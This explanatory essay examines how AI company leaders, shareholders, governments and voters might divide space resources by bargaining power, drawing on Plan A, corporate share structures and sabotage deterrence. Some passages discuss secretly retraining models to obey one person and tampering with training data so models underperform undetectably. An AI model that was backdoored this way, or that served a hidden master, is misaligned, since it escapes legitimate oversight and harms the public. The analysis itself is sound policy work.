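# Dividing Space Resources by Bargaining Power, and What It Costs in Fairness and Cooperation

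## What would be divided, and why the question could arise by 2040

Space resources are the matter, energy and locations beyond Earth, from the planets and asteroids of the solar system to the farthest galaxies that a spacecraft could still reach. They include almost everything that people could ever use. For most of history, the question of who should have them had no practical importance because nobody could reach them. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may change that within decades, and some AI researchers and philosophers now ask who would decide the division if it were made around 2040. The likely candidates are the leaders of AI companies, their shareholders, governments and, through governments, electorates. One worry is that each party would get whatever it had the power to take or hold out for, rather than a share decided on principle.

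### What lies within reach

Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and people use energy equal to roughly 0.01% of what Earth receives, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. The Sun therefore puts out some twenty trillion times as much energy as humanity uses. According to the paper, capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would raise world energy use a hundredfold, and solar farms in space could then capture more than a billion times that amount. Materials that are fairly scarce on Earth are also far more plentiful in asteroids, moons and other planets.

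The galaxies contain far more than all of that. The expansion of the universe carries most of them away too fast for any spacecraft to catch, but about 10 billion remain reachable in principle, each with around 100 billion stars. Another estimate puts the reachable ordinary matter (atoms, as opposed to dark matter) at about 20 billion times the Milky Way's. Divided equally among the eight billion people now alive, that would give each person two and a half Milky Ways' worth. People have already tried to estimate what a galaxy would sell for at auction.

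Probes could settle other star systems without anyone traveling there in person. A probe could carry information and enough machinery to build a settlement from local materials, and then to build more probes. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun puts out in a minute. A real launch would need more than this minimum, because launchers waste some energy and the probes must also slow down when they arrive. At that speed, the probes would reach the ten nearest star systems in around a decade and most of the reachable galaxies in 30 billion years. People alive today could therefore use the solar system's resources themselves, and might also decide who gets galaxies that probes would reach long after their deaths.

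### How AI could bring the question forward

At ordinary rates of growth, the division of space resources would not matter by 2040. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, so a billionfold increase, or about thirty doublings, would take about 700 years. The argument for an earlier date is that the economy could double much faster.

It starts with an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do most AI research and capabilities rise very fast. Better systems find ways to build still better ones. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research. If doubling the research effort at least doubles the software's performance, progress can sustain itself. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles performance but the next improves it by only 50%, and the one after that by less, progress slows after an initial burst. *Preparing for the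 Intelligence Explosion* estimates a roughly even chance that the loop accelerates.

The paper's wider argument does not depend on the loop. On the trends of early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year while the hardware available for running models grew about 2.5-fold, so the effective population of AI workers could grow some 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. In the paper's model, fitting a century of technological progress into a decade requires total research effort to grow 600-fold, or a little less than double every year. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human effort. The argument needs this wide margin for error because research also depends on laboratories, physical experiments and drug trials, and these do not grow 25-fold a year. The paper allows a further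 factor of ten for such delays, but that figure is a guess.

Putting solar farms in orbit would require what the paper calls an industrial explosion, not just faster invention. If AI and dexterous robots could do almost all skilled labour, factories could build more factories without waiting for workers, and output might double every few years or even every few months. Thirty doublings would take thirty years at one a year, but less than eight years at one every three months. No economy has ever grown this fast, so the estimate is based on how quickly existing factories produce equipment and on living things, which copy themselves even faster. Even a doubling every two years would put most of the Sun's energy output within reach during the lifetime of today's children.

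Some industry is already heading for orbit. The cost of launching a kilogram has fallen from roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle to less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and the company is aiming for about $10, according to *Space governance*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Gough (2026), *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers*, reports that in November 2026 the US communications regulator approved SpaceX's plan for up to a million satellites for AI computing, despite protests from astronomers. The licence requires the first of these orbital data centres by November 2033 and the full set by 2040, according to *The Orbital Enclosure*, a hostile opinion piece in Common Dreams. The licence doesn't guarantee that the satellites will be built, and even a million of them in low orbit would catch only a tiny fraction of the sunlight at issue. But the approval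 shows that the first claims can arrive early and that a single national regulator can grant them.

### Plan A and the year 2040

The date 2040 comes from Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Plan A, whose full scenario is called *AI 2040*, describes how the group thinks the world should handle superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at almost every mental task. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and hold off superintelligence until 2040. It would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement.

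The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains how the plan works in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side's inspectors can audit. Companies keep training models up to a capability limit that the two countries raise together. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts, and set huge numbers of these systems to work on making AI trustworthy. Meanwhile, the economy grows at double-digit and even triple-digit annual rates.

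Waiting fifty years would be risky for three reasons. Arms-control treaties tend to decay. Chips also get better, until a dangerous system could fit on hardware that is easy to hide. And a government that had concealed the missing 1.5% of chips might use them to build a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. The planners estimate that this would take somewhat more than a decade. Still, the 2040 date is loose. Alexander says that the intelligence explosion follows so soon after that year's handover of certain powers to AI mainly for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems of the day advise it.

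An epilogue and a supplement, the Space Governance Plan, sketch rules for dividing space. Alexander writes that the team took the topic out of the main text because it feared Washington policymakers would balk at a discussion of which type of auction should decide who gets how many galaxies.

The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as what should happen, so it is not a forecast of when superintelligence will come. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likens it to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. The group's actual forecast is much earlier. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that a company would choose to keep over a team of the world's best human researchers, would likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Three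 months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 at a little under 50%.

A report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, influenced these forecasters most. It found that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly thanks to AI itself. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check much of the report. Many people also dispute the premises behind such forecasts. In Plan A, the world gets more than ten years of warning before anyone has to divide space resources, but if the forecasters are right and nobody slows down, much the same companies and governments would face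 that question with hardly any warning.

### Division by bargaining power

Suppose Ana and Ben own adjoining plots, and a builder will pay $300,000 for the two together. Ana's plot alone would sell for $120,000 and Ben's for $40,000. These amounts are their fallbacks, meaning what each would get without an agreement. A joint sale would bring in $140,000 more than separate sales. If they split that gain evenly, which is the simplest assumption in bargaining theory, Ana gets $190,000 and Ben gets $110,000. The split would be the same even if Ben had debts or Ana had inherited her plot last week.

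Now suppose the only road to Ana's plot crosses Ben's, so her plot would bring just $40,000 on its own. An even split of the gain now gives each of them $150,000. Ben's share rises, even though his land and fallback haven't changed, because Ana would get less without a deal.

Bargaining power is the ability to get a larger share in an agreement because one can do well without the agreement or can block it. In an allocation by power, bargaining power determines each party's share, regardless of what anyone deserves or needs. This doesn't require violence or bad faith.

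A country or company with its own rockets, robots and advanced AI would have a strong fallback, since it could start work on the asteroids whether or not anyone else agreed. A rival with none of these might still be able to obstruct it. In Forethought's podcast *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss ways to do this, such as jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. A party that could neither go alone nor obstruct the others would depend on their generosity. Most countries and most people may be in that position.

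### Why an early division might last

People have eventually redrawn most borders on Earth. A first division of space could be harder to undo, and could lead to lock-in, where nobody can reverse it in practice.

On Earth, a temporary military advantage can already bring lasting control of territory. Russia's land area grew about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better weapons, and as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out, the modern state still draws much of its power from that land, several revolutions later. In space, an early lead could also compound. Whoever builds the first factories on the Moon or an asteroid can make the next ones from local material instead of launching it from Earth, and can occupy the best orbits first. A temporary lead in technology would then become a lasting lead in resources, perhaps without any fighting.

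Distances beyond the solar system are so great that if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, nearby galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years, according to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026). Any response would take at least as long again to arrive. The division could also happen quickly. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which someone launches a great many self-replicating probes at once, and those probes settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle. Whoever wrote the probes' instructions would have chosen the owners and the rules. The writer Holden Karnofsky, quoted in the 80,000 Hours guide, suggests that such a choice could be "stable for many billions of years."

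How firmly a division of space resources would hold depends partly on whether a star system is easier to defend than to attack. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* tentatively concludes that it is, which would let the first arrivals keep what they had. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that the openness of space favours the attacker. In that case the first division would not last, but force would decide what replaced it, so the result would be little fairer.

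How much the first division matters also depends on whether the owners' values would last. Under the forum post *AI 2040 Plan A*, one commenter doubted that even dogmatic settlers would keep the same dogma for more than a couple of thousand years. Another replied that a believer could instruct an AI to keep them faithful, and that others would copy the practice. The reply is somewhat persuasive, because a society could copy and store an AI's values exactly, which no church or party has managed with its members. All of this is speculative, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges of its own scenario, but even a modest chance of lock-in would make the first division worth more care than an ordinary one.

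Dividing space resources by power would be unfair because shares would go to whoever happened to hold the rockets, chips and armies in one decade. People who held none of these, including everyone born later, would live with the result as long as it lasted.

The other harm could come much sooner, before anyone had launched a probe. The expectation of a division is enough to cause it, even if the division never takes place. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critical essay on Plan A, credits the Space Governance Plan with the observation that people who expect bargaining power to settle the future will spend the intelligence explosion competing for power, putting effort into a larger future share when they could be making the future safer or richer. A company that expects this has reason to resist any safety measure that might delay it, and a government has reason to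 suspect that every proposal to slow down is a rival's attempt to catch up.

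## The power of AI company leaders and shareholders

The leaders of AI companies could end up with a large say over space resources, even though their companies own no asteroids or stars, because they may control what anyone would need to reach those resources, including money, rockets, computing capacity and the AI systems that design and run the machines. How that say would be divided among a chief executive, a board and shareholders depends on each company's rules, which differ a great deal between Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI.

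### From a company to a say over space

If one company's AI systems took over its research before any rival's did, its models would improve faster than the others, and a short lead could become a large one. Kokotajlo asked about a hundred people, some 40% of them employees of leading AI companies, how far ahead the first company to automate its research would be. The typical answer was about three months, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), a Hungarian article on Plan A. If AI packed a century of progress into a decade, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the ordinary rate. That is probably too little for a company to impose its will on the world, but if progress were faster still, the same three months would give it a much larger advantage. Meanwhile, the leader could put its systems to work on rockets, mining robots and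 factories.

Developers train their models to put some instructions above others, so that a customer can't tell a model to ignore the developer's rules. Whoever controls this training could decide whether the models, including the copies that run factories and space probes, answer to the chief executive, the board or the law. According to Qubit, Plan A warns that if AI does turn out to obey people, a handful of them, or even one, could command the world's only army of superintelligences. An engineer with enough access might gain such control in secret, without any official authority. But if training doesn't reliably produce obedient models, nobody has this power.

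Wealthy people without rockets could buy them or book launches. Anthropic's seven founders have each been worth more than $20 billion on paper since the company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company holds about $230 billion in cash, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). The founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, though a headline in Fortune describes the pledge as "voluntary, revocable". These fortunes are useful only while other people honour contracts and accept money, and it's uncertain whether property claims would survive superintelligence.

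An AI company that doesn't own its computers depends on their owners. Anthropic rents capacity in two groups of SpaceX data centres for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can cancel with ninety days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In a dispute, SpaceX could threaten to withdraw some of the computers behind a competitor's models, while Anthropic could threaten to withdraw $15 billion a year. Each side's bargaining power depends on how fast it could find another customer or supplier. An AI company without rockets would need a similar deal to get into space, even if it had the best models, and would get poor terms if one supplier did nearly all the launching.

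### Control rights and income rights

An ordinary share combines control rights with income rights. Control rights let shareholders decide what a company does, usually by voting for directors, and income rights entitle them to a share of its profits. A founder who needs money but wants to stay in charge can sell most of the income rights and keep most of the control rights.

Suppose a company's founder holds 100 shares with ten votes each, and the public holds 900 with one vote each. The founder gets 10% of any profits the company pays out, but casts 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 53%. If the company later sells the public another 200 shares, the founder's votes fall to 1,000 out of 2,100, or 48%, and the public can outvote the founder.

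A share with a fixed percentage of the votes removes that danger. If the founder also had a single share that always carried 50.1% of the votes, the company could issue as many new shares as it liked. The founder could sell the other 100 shares and still win every vote, while receiving none of the profits.

For space resources, control rights would matter more than income rights. Holders of control rights would decide whether the company built probes, whose orders its models followed, and whether it kept, sold or gave away what it reached. Holders of income rights would share any profit left after those decisions, and there might be none if the company gave its mines on the Moon to a government or a charity.

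### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic separates the two kinds of rights almost completely. Its October 2026 filing, made before its listing, sets out five classes of shares. Lichtenberg (2026) describes each class in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Control rights | Income rights |
|---|---|---|---|
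| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A holding company that belongs to the seven founders | One share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | One share that elects a majority of the board | No |
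| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on limited matters | No |

After the listing, each founder has about 3.2% of the Class A shares and 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together, the founders' Class A shares carry about 11% of the vote, and the Class F share raises their total to about 61%. Yet they own only about 10% of the company, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026).

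Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Four founders together own roughly 6% of the company. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes split the same way as the public's Class A votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The trust is meant to keep the company to its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and has to act through the directors it elects, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Its trustees, who include former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the head of a national security think tank, have no financial stake in the company.

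Even the right to fill a majority of board seats may not give the trust a majority in practice. Before the listing, the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of those four was vacant. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026).

The founders and employees together can also overrule the trust, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He expects the founders' share to last until well after the date by which Anthropic itself anticipates a singularity, roughly another name for an intelligence explosion. The founders may therefore be able to overrule the trust during the period that matters most for space resources, as long as enough employees side with them.

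Who could stop a decision depends on what is being decided. If Anthropic wanted to merge with a rocket company, the board would have to approve and the shareholders would then vote, so both the trust's directors and the founders could stop it. A decision to have the models design probes, or to change whose orders the models follow, would need no shareholder vote. Management could make it unless the directors found out and objected.

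### SpaceX under one person's control

SpaceX already has most of the assets that Anthropic would have to rent or buy. It makes rockets, runs the Starlink satellite network and, since February 2026, owns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI had bought the social network X a year earlier, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX's listing in June 2026 raised $86 billion, the record until Anthropic's listing, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026).

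Its voting rules resemble the example of the founder with ten votes a share. Class A shares, which the public buys, have one vote each, and Class B shares have ten. Before the listing, Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). At the expected price, his stake was worth around $700 billion and the whole company $1.75 trillion, based on figures in Fortune (2026). So Musk had about 40% of the income rights and more than twice that share of the votes.

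Class B shareholders also elect most of the board. Only a majority of their votes can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, according to the prospectus, as quoted in *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026). Musk holds 93.6% of those votes, so he could be removed only if he voted for it. At Anthropic, four people would have to agree to exercise control, and they would face a board elected mostly by a trust.

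SpaceX's board granted Musk a further billion Class B shares, which he receives only if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and Mars has a permanent colony of at least one million people. Fortune puts their potential value at $600 billion or more. Another award, of 300 million shares, depends partly on building data centres in space with a capacity of 100 terawatts, roughly five times the power that humanity uses today. Both awards give Musk an incentive to expand into space on a large scale, and because Class B shares carry ten votes each, the Mars award would also give him more control of SpaceX. Neither award gives SpaceX a legal claim to Mars or to anything else in space.

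The US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), licensed the data centres in November 2026, so they are now more than pay targets. Each of the planned million satellites would be 70 to 75 metres long, about the length of a jumbo jet, and would orbit 500 to 1,002 kilometres up, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports that SpaceX's application called the project a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all the energy its star produces. The company hopes to launch the first satellite in 2028.

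SpaceX's licence gives it until November 2040 to finish launching the satellites, according to *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026). SpaceX would have to launch an average of more than 200 a day from the beginning of 2028 to meet that deadline, so it may well fall short. Even a tenth of the total would fill a good deal of a limited region, and later arrivals would have to work around it.

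SpaceX's strongest claim to a say over space may be its rockets. In the podcast with Parrack and Davidson, Forethought explores why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship, its large reusable rocket, is flying. Launch capacity is the mass that rockets could carry to orbit in a given time, so a lead in both size and reuse could produce a very large share by increasing the load per flight and the number of flights. As a hypothetical example, a fleet that carried five times as much per flight as all the others and flew twenty times as often would lift a hundred times as much, or about 99% of the total.

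The two researchers also discuss whether the United States could use this lead to "pull up the ladder" and keep rivals out of space. One possible tool is Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence with interceptors in orbit. An interceptor that can hit a missile on its way up could presumably hit a rocket too. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to dominate space but not use it.

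The 99% figure is a projection that depends on Starship flying routinely and on nobody else soon having a similar rocket. Starship doesn't yet fly routinely. On one flight, its booster exploded a day before the launchpad's mechanical arms caught the returning ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). The figure also describes a country's share, but a company would own the rockets. Musk could refuse to launch a competitor's cargo, but would find it much harder to refuse the US government, which accounts for about a fifth of SpaceX's business, according to Semafor.

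### OpenAI and the limits of a board's power

OpenAI has no equivalent of Musk's ten-vote shares or the Anthropic founders' 50.1%. In October 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, which means its directors must weigh a public mission alongside profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints those directors. On paper, this gives the chief executive, Sam Altman, much less power than Musk.

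Events at OpenAI in 2023 suggest that a company's formal rules can mislead about who holds power. The board, which had no duty to make money for shareholders, fired Altman and said it had lost confidence in him. Five days later he was back, and two of the three directors who had fired him resigned, as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff had all pressured the board. The directors had the control rights, but the company needed the investors' money and the employees' work, and it might have lost both if the board had not reinstated Altman.

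Only three companies have given guardians of a mission the power to override investors in a for-profit business, according to a Fortune (2026) article on a Harvard Law School paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter. One failed spectacularly, OpenAI's arrangement broke down once, and Anthropic's is the third. Fried argues that OpenAI's restructuring didn't solve the underlying problem. Three cases are too few to show how often such guardians succeed, but the OpenAI case is a reason to doubt that Anthropic's trust could win a fight against both the company's founders and its staff.

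### Employees, courts, regulators and governments

Employees saved Altman's job, and in other circumstances they could stop a leader who tried to seize too much, but they would need to act together. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI and joined a protest outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. His resignation and the protest did not stop the listing, which broke the record.

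Employees' power may also shrink just when it matters. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and today a mass resignation would cripple it. If AI systems did nearly all the research, the company could continue without most of the people who might object. The systems might refuse an improper order, but only if their developers had intended it or the training had gone wrong.

Courts can make companies pay and can overturn some decisions. In May 2026 a jury ruled against Musk in a lawsuit against OpenAI. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. But lawsuits usually take years, and a company with a three-month lead in an intelligence explosion could radically change the situation before a judge had heard the case.

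Regulators can act in advance, since a company needs permission to launch and to use radio frequencies. Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to refuse SpaceX's plan for orbital data centres, citing the risk of collisions and of satellites that fail before anyone can dispose of them. SpaceX promised precautions, such as testing each satellite in a low orbit before raising it, and the FCC approved the plan. According to Szondy, SpaceX will lose the licence if it misses the 2033 deadline for the first satellite. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, praised the project as a boost to American economic leadership. A regulator that sees a company's success as a national success is a weak check on that company, though it could become a strong one if the government changed its view.

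Behind the regulator stands the state, which could seize a company's data centres, launch sites and models. No share structure offers protection against that.

### What ordinary shareholders could decide

Anthropic says in its filing that its public shareholders, who hold Class A stock, generally can't affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote". They do decide the outcome if the founders can't agree among themselves. That is unlikely with seven founders voting on a yes-or-no question, but it could happen if one left and the other six split evenly. Public shareholders at SpaceX don't have even this influence. They vote for the directors whom Class B doesn't choose, but Musk has a majority in that vote too.

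Small investors also own little of Anthropic. They received 15% of the 980 million shares on offer, which is about 1% of the company. Many more people will own a little of it through their pensions. The research firm Intropic estimates that index funds could account for up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of 2026. The managers of such funds normally cast the votes, so pension savers wouldn't take part in shareholder votes, and the founders have enough votes to decide the outcome anyway.

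Shareholders can still sell their shares, complain in public, propose resolutions and sometimes sue. Selling lowers the share price, which makes it more expensive for a company to raise money, but Anthropic has indicated that it probably won't sell new shares again for the foreseeable future. Companies can also ignore complaints for years. Shareholder activists raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings long before the $18 billion settlement, and the company resisted them. Its shareholders then bore the cost of a policy they had been unable to change.

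Their income rights could still be worth an extraordinary amount. Suppose, as an extreme case, that Anthropic came to own all the space resources within reach and divided them among its shareholders. Someone with about $220 of stock, or a little over two shares at the first day's closing price, would then get as much as they would if the resources were divided equally among the world's eight billion people. A saver with $10,000 in the company would get about 45 times that amount, and most people would get nothing.

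For that to happen, the people in control would have to keep their promises to small shareholders when nobody could force them to. They would also have to choose to pay out the gains. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it can put its mission ahead of profit, and it has warned investors not to see their purchase in "purely transactional terms".

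## The power of governments and electorates

Governments have power over AI companies and their shareholders through armed force, laws, taxes and spies. Some governments also control the supply of chips the companies need. Electorates would influence the division of space resources mainly through their governments, so their power depends on whether those governments still have to please them.

### What a government can do to a company

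Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do. The first project to build it might come to govern the world, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), but a private company is less likely to do so than a government or a group of governments. The company's own government has far more armed force, can monitor the company, and can take it over once it looks too powerful. The threat alone may give the government influence, because executives who expect a takeover have good reason to offer it a say beforehand.

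Governments can also send people to prison. Commenters on the LessWrong post *On Owning Galaxies* argued about whether Sam Altman could secretly retrain OpenAI's models to obey him personally. One thought almost nobody would risk prison for this when they could simply become a trillionaire. Another replied that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people, and that a chief executive's staff might go along with such a plan. The law would deter such a plot only if someone reported it while the police could still act.

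Governments also have the less dramatic power to tax. A government that taxed AI companies heavily would get part of whatever they earned in space, even if it owned no rockets. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, in 2022, as Drago and Laine note in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They expect governments to rely more on these taxes as AI replaces workers who pay income tax.

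Governments also have power over chips, since they can ban chip exports or seize the chips on their territory. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state's strength used to depend on its wealth and population, but that once AI does the work, it will depend on how good the state's AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. A US congressional commission has proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Such a project could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, to send chips to a guarded compound in the desert.

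Rivalry between governments weakens their control over companies. *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which the US government realises in the late 2020s that it has little control over AI while the race continues. It could slow American companies down, but its analysts keep warning that China would carry on. In the scenario, the two governments therefore have to reach a deal before either can make full use of its power at home.

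### Sabotage as something to trade

A state that has fallen behind in AI can still threaten to sabotage the leader's project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Spies might start by reading a developer's internal messages. Insiders or hackers could then tamper with the training data or the model so that it performed worse than expected. Because training runs are hard to predict, the developer might never find out why. If that failed, the state could openly attack cooling systems and power plants, and finally fire missiles at data centres.

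Suppose a project would be worth 100 to the leading state if nobody interfered, and nothing to its rival. A rival that can't interfere gets nothing. But if the rival has a 50% chance of wrecking the project, then without an agreement the leader can expect only 50, and the rival still nothing. An agreement to leave the project alone would raise their combined total to 100. If they split the extra 50 evenly, the leader gets 75 and the rival 25, even though the rival has built nothing.

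The threat would work only if the leader believed it, and the leader might doubt it because sabotage could bring retaliation and wouldn't directly enrich the saboteur. Hendrycks and colleagues think states would carry it out because a rival's superintelligence would endanger them whether the rival controlled it or lost control. They suggest that states use the threat to demand inspections of each other's data centres. A state could use the same threat to demand a share of space resources.

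Protecting a project is difficult. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, by the paper's estimate. Insiders and hackers could still gain access to it, and rivals could attack before it was finished.

Still, the comparison with nuclear deterrence probably makes sabotage look more reliable than it is. Stuxnet, the paper's model for sabotage, was a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but it only delayed the Iranian programme. A rival might also learn of the crucial progress too late if it took a few months in data centres already running, and by then the leader's AI might be able to stop an attack. Sabotage is therefore most useful as leverage before an intelligence explosion, and a lagging state has reason to bargain early.

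### What different states could bring

The United States has the strongest position. It is home to leading AI companies, it licenses their launches, and SpaceX may soon give it nearly all the world's launch capacity. But it depends on other countries for parts of its chip supply, and it has many large data centres that an enemy could attack.

China has AI companies, nuclear weapons and the means to sabotage American projects. It might also build robots and factories faster than the United States. In their podcast for Forethought, Parrack and Davidson ask whether dominance in space would compensate the United States if China's industry on Earth outgrew American industry. China could also offer to stop competing. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) describes a deal in which China lets the United States go through the intelligence explosion alone, in return for a share of the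 power and benefits and a guarantee of Chinese sovereignty. Each side would track the other's chips or researchers to check for cheating.

Forethought argues that the United States should prefer a certain 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of getting all of it and a 20% chance of getting nothing. Both options give 80% of the pie on average, so the certain share is better only if the last fifth is worth less to the United States than a fifth of the value of the whole. That seems right for a government that wants wealth and security for its citizens, who could hardly use a billionth of these resources. A government that wanted as many galaxies as possible might take the gamble.

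Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential or nearly essential parts of the chip supply chain. New chip factories and the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits take a long time to build, so Forethought expects these countries to have substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. They could refuse to supply a project unless it gave them access to its AI.

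That power might not last. An AI project could keep using its existing chips during an embargo, and better software makes those much more productive every year. The project could therefore keep improving for some time, and might use that time to design replacements for the missing equipment. The four countries could also fail to act together, since each might gain by making its own deal with the US government.

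Most countries have no frontier AI company and no important part of the chip supply chain. Some could host data centres and then tax or seize them, as Malaysia could with the $15 billion expansion Google has announced there. Countries that expected to live under someone else's world government might also try to steal the leading AI system or attack its data centres. Forethought therefore recommends that the leading project give outsiders major benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty. But a small country without good hackers or missiles has little to threaten anyone with, and would depend on others being generous or keeping to rules they had already accepted.

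### When one project is far ahead

These sources of leverage would lose most of their value if one project gained a decisive strategic advantage. According to *AGI and World Government*, such a project might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. It might also take control of space resources and exclude everyone else. Forethought calls this scenario speculative, and it would require very fast, long-lasting progress that didn't depend on outside suppliers.

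Nuclear weapons make it harder for one state to dominate the others completely. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between a state with a "strategic monopoly", which has nothing to fear from its rivals, and one that is stronger than its rivals in most ways but still has to fear their nuclear weapons. AI might help a state reach a monopoly by locating enemy submarines and mobile launchers, or by making missile defences work. A smaller advantage might be enough in space. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war to defend its own cities, but few would believe the same threat over an asteroid, so a leading state might claim most of the solar system without first defeating anyone.

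Plan A expects the winner of a race to have only a small lead. Even so, the AI Futures Project thinks the winner might be the only one with superintelligence for some months. According to Qubit, when Kokotajlo asked his audience how much of a typical three-month lead a company would give up for safety, the usual answer was only about a third.

Drago and Laine instead expect several strong competitors, because they think robots and other physical bottlenecks will slow the leader down. They wrote in April 2025, before METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research so much. Their argument is now weaker for software than for the army and the space industry, which the leader would have to physically build.

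### Why governments have needed their citizens

If a government took control of the leading project, its citizens would need some way to control the government. Voters can dismiss it at the next election. People have also had power over governments that never held an election, because a state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

Drago and Laine argue that automation would remove this older source of power. States build schools and run honest courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. If AI companies produced most of the revenue, a government would gain little by educating people or keeping them healthy. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than their peers.

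Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. From 1995 to 2014, both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share resource wealth when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine think that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones would make revolts much less frightening to rulers.

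Weapons have shifted power between rulers and subjects before. Bronze was so scarce that only a small ruling elite could fight with it. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, which spread power more widely. If a few people controlled the factories and software behind an army of robots, its effect would be closer to that of bronze, concentrating power in their hands.

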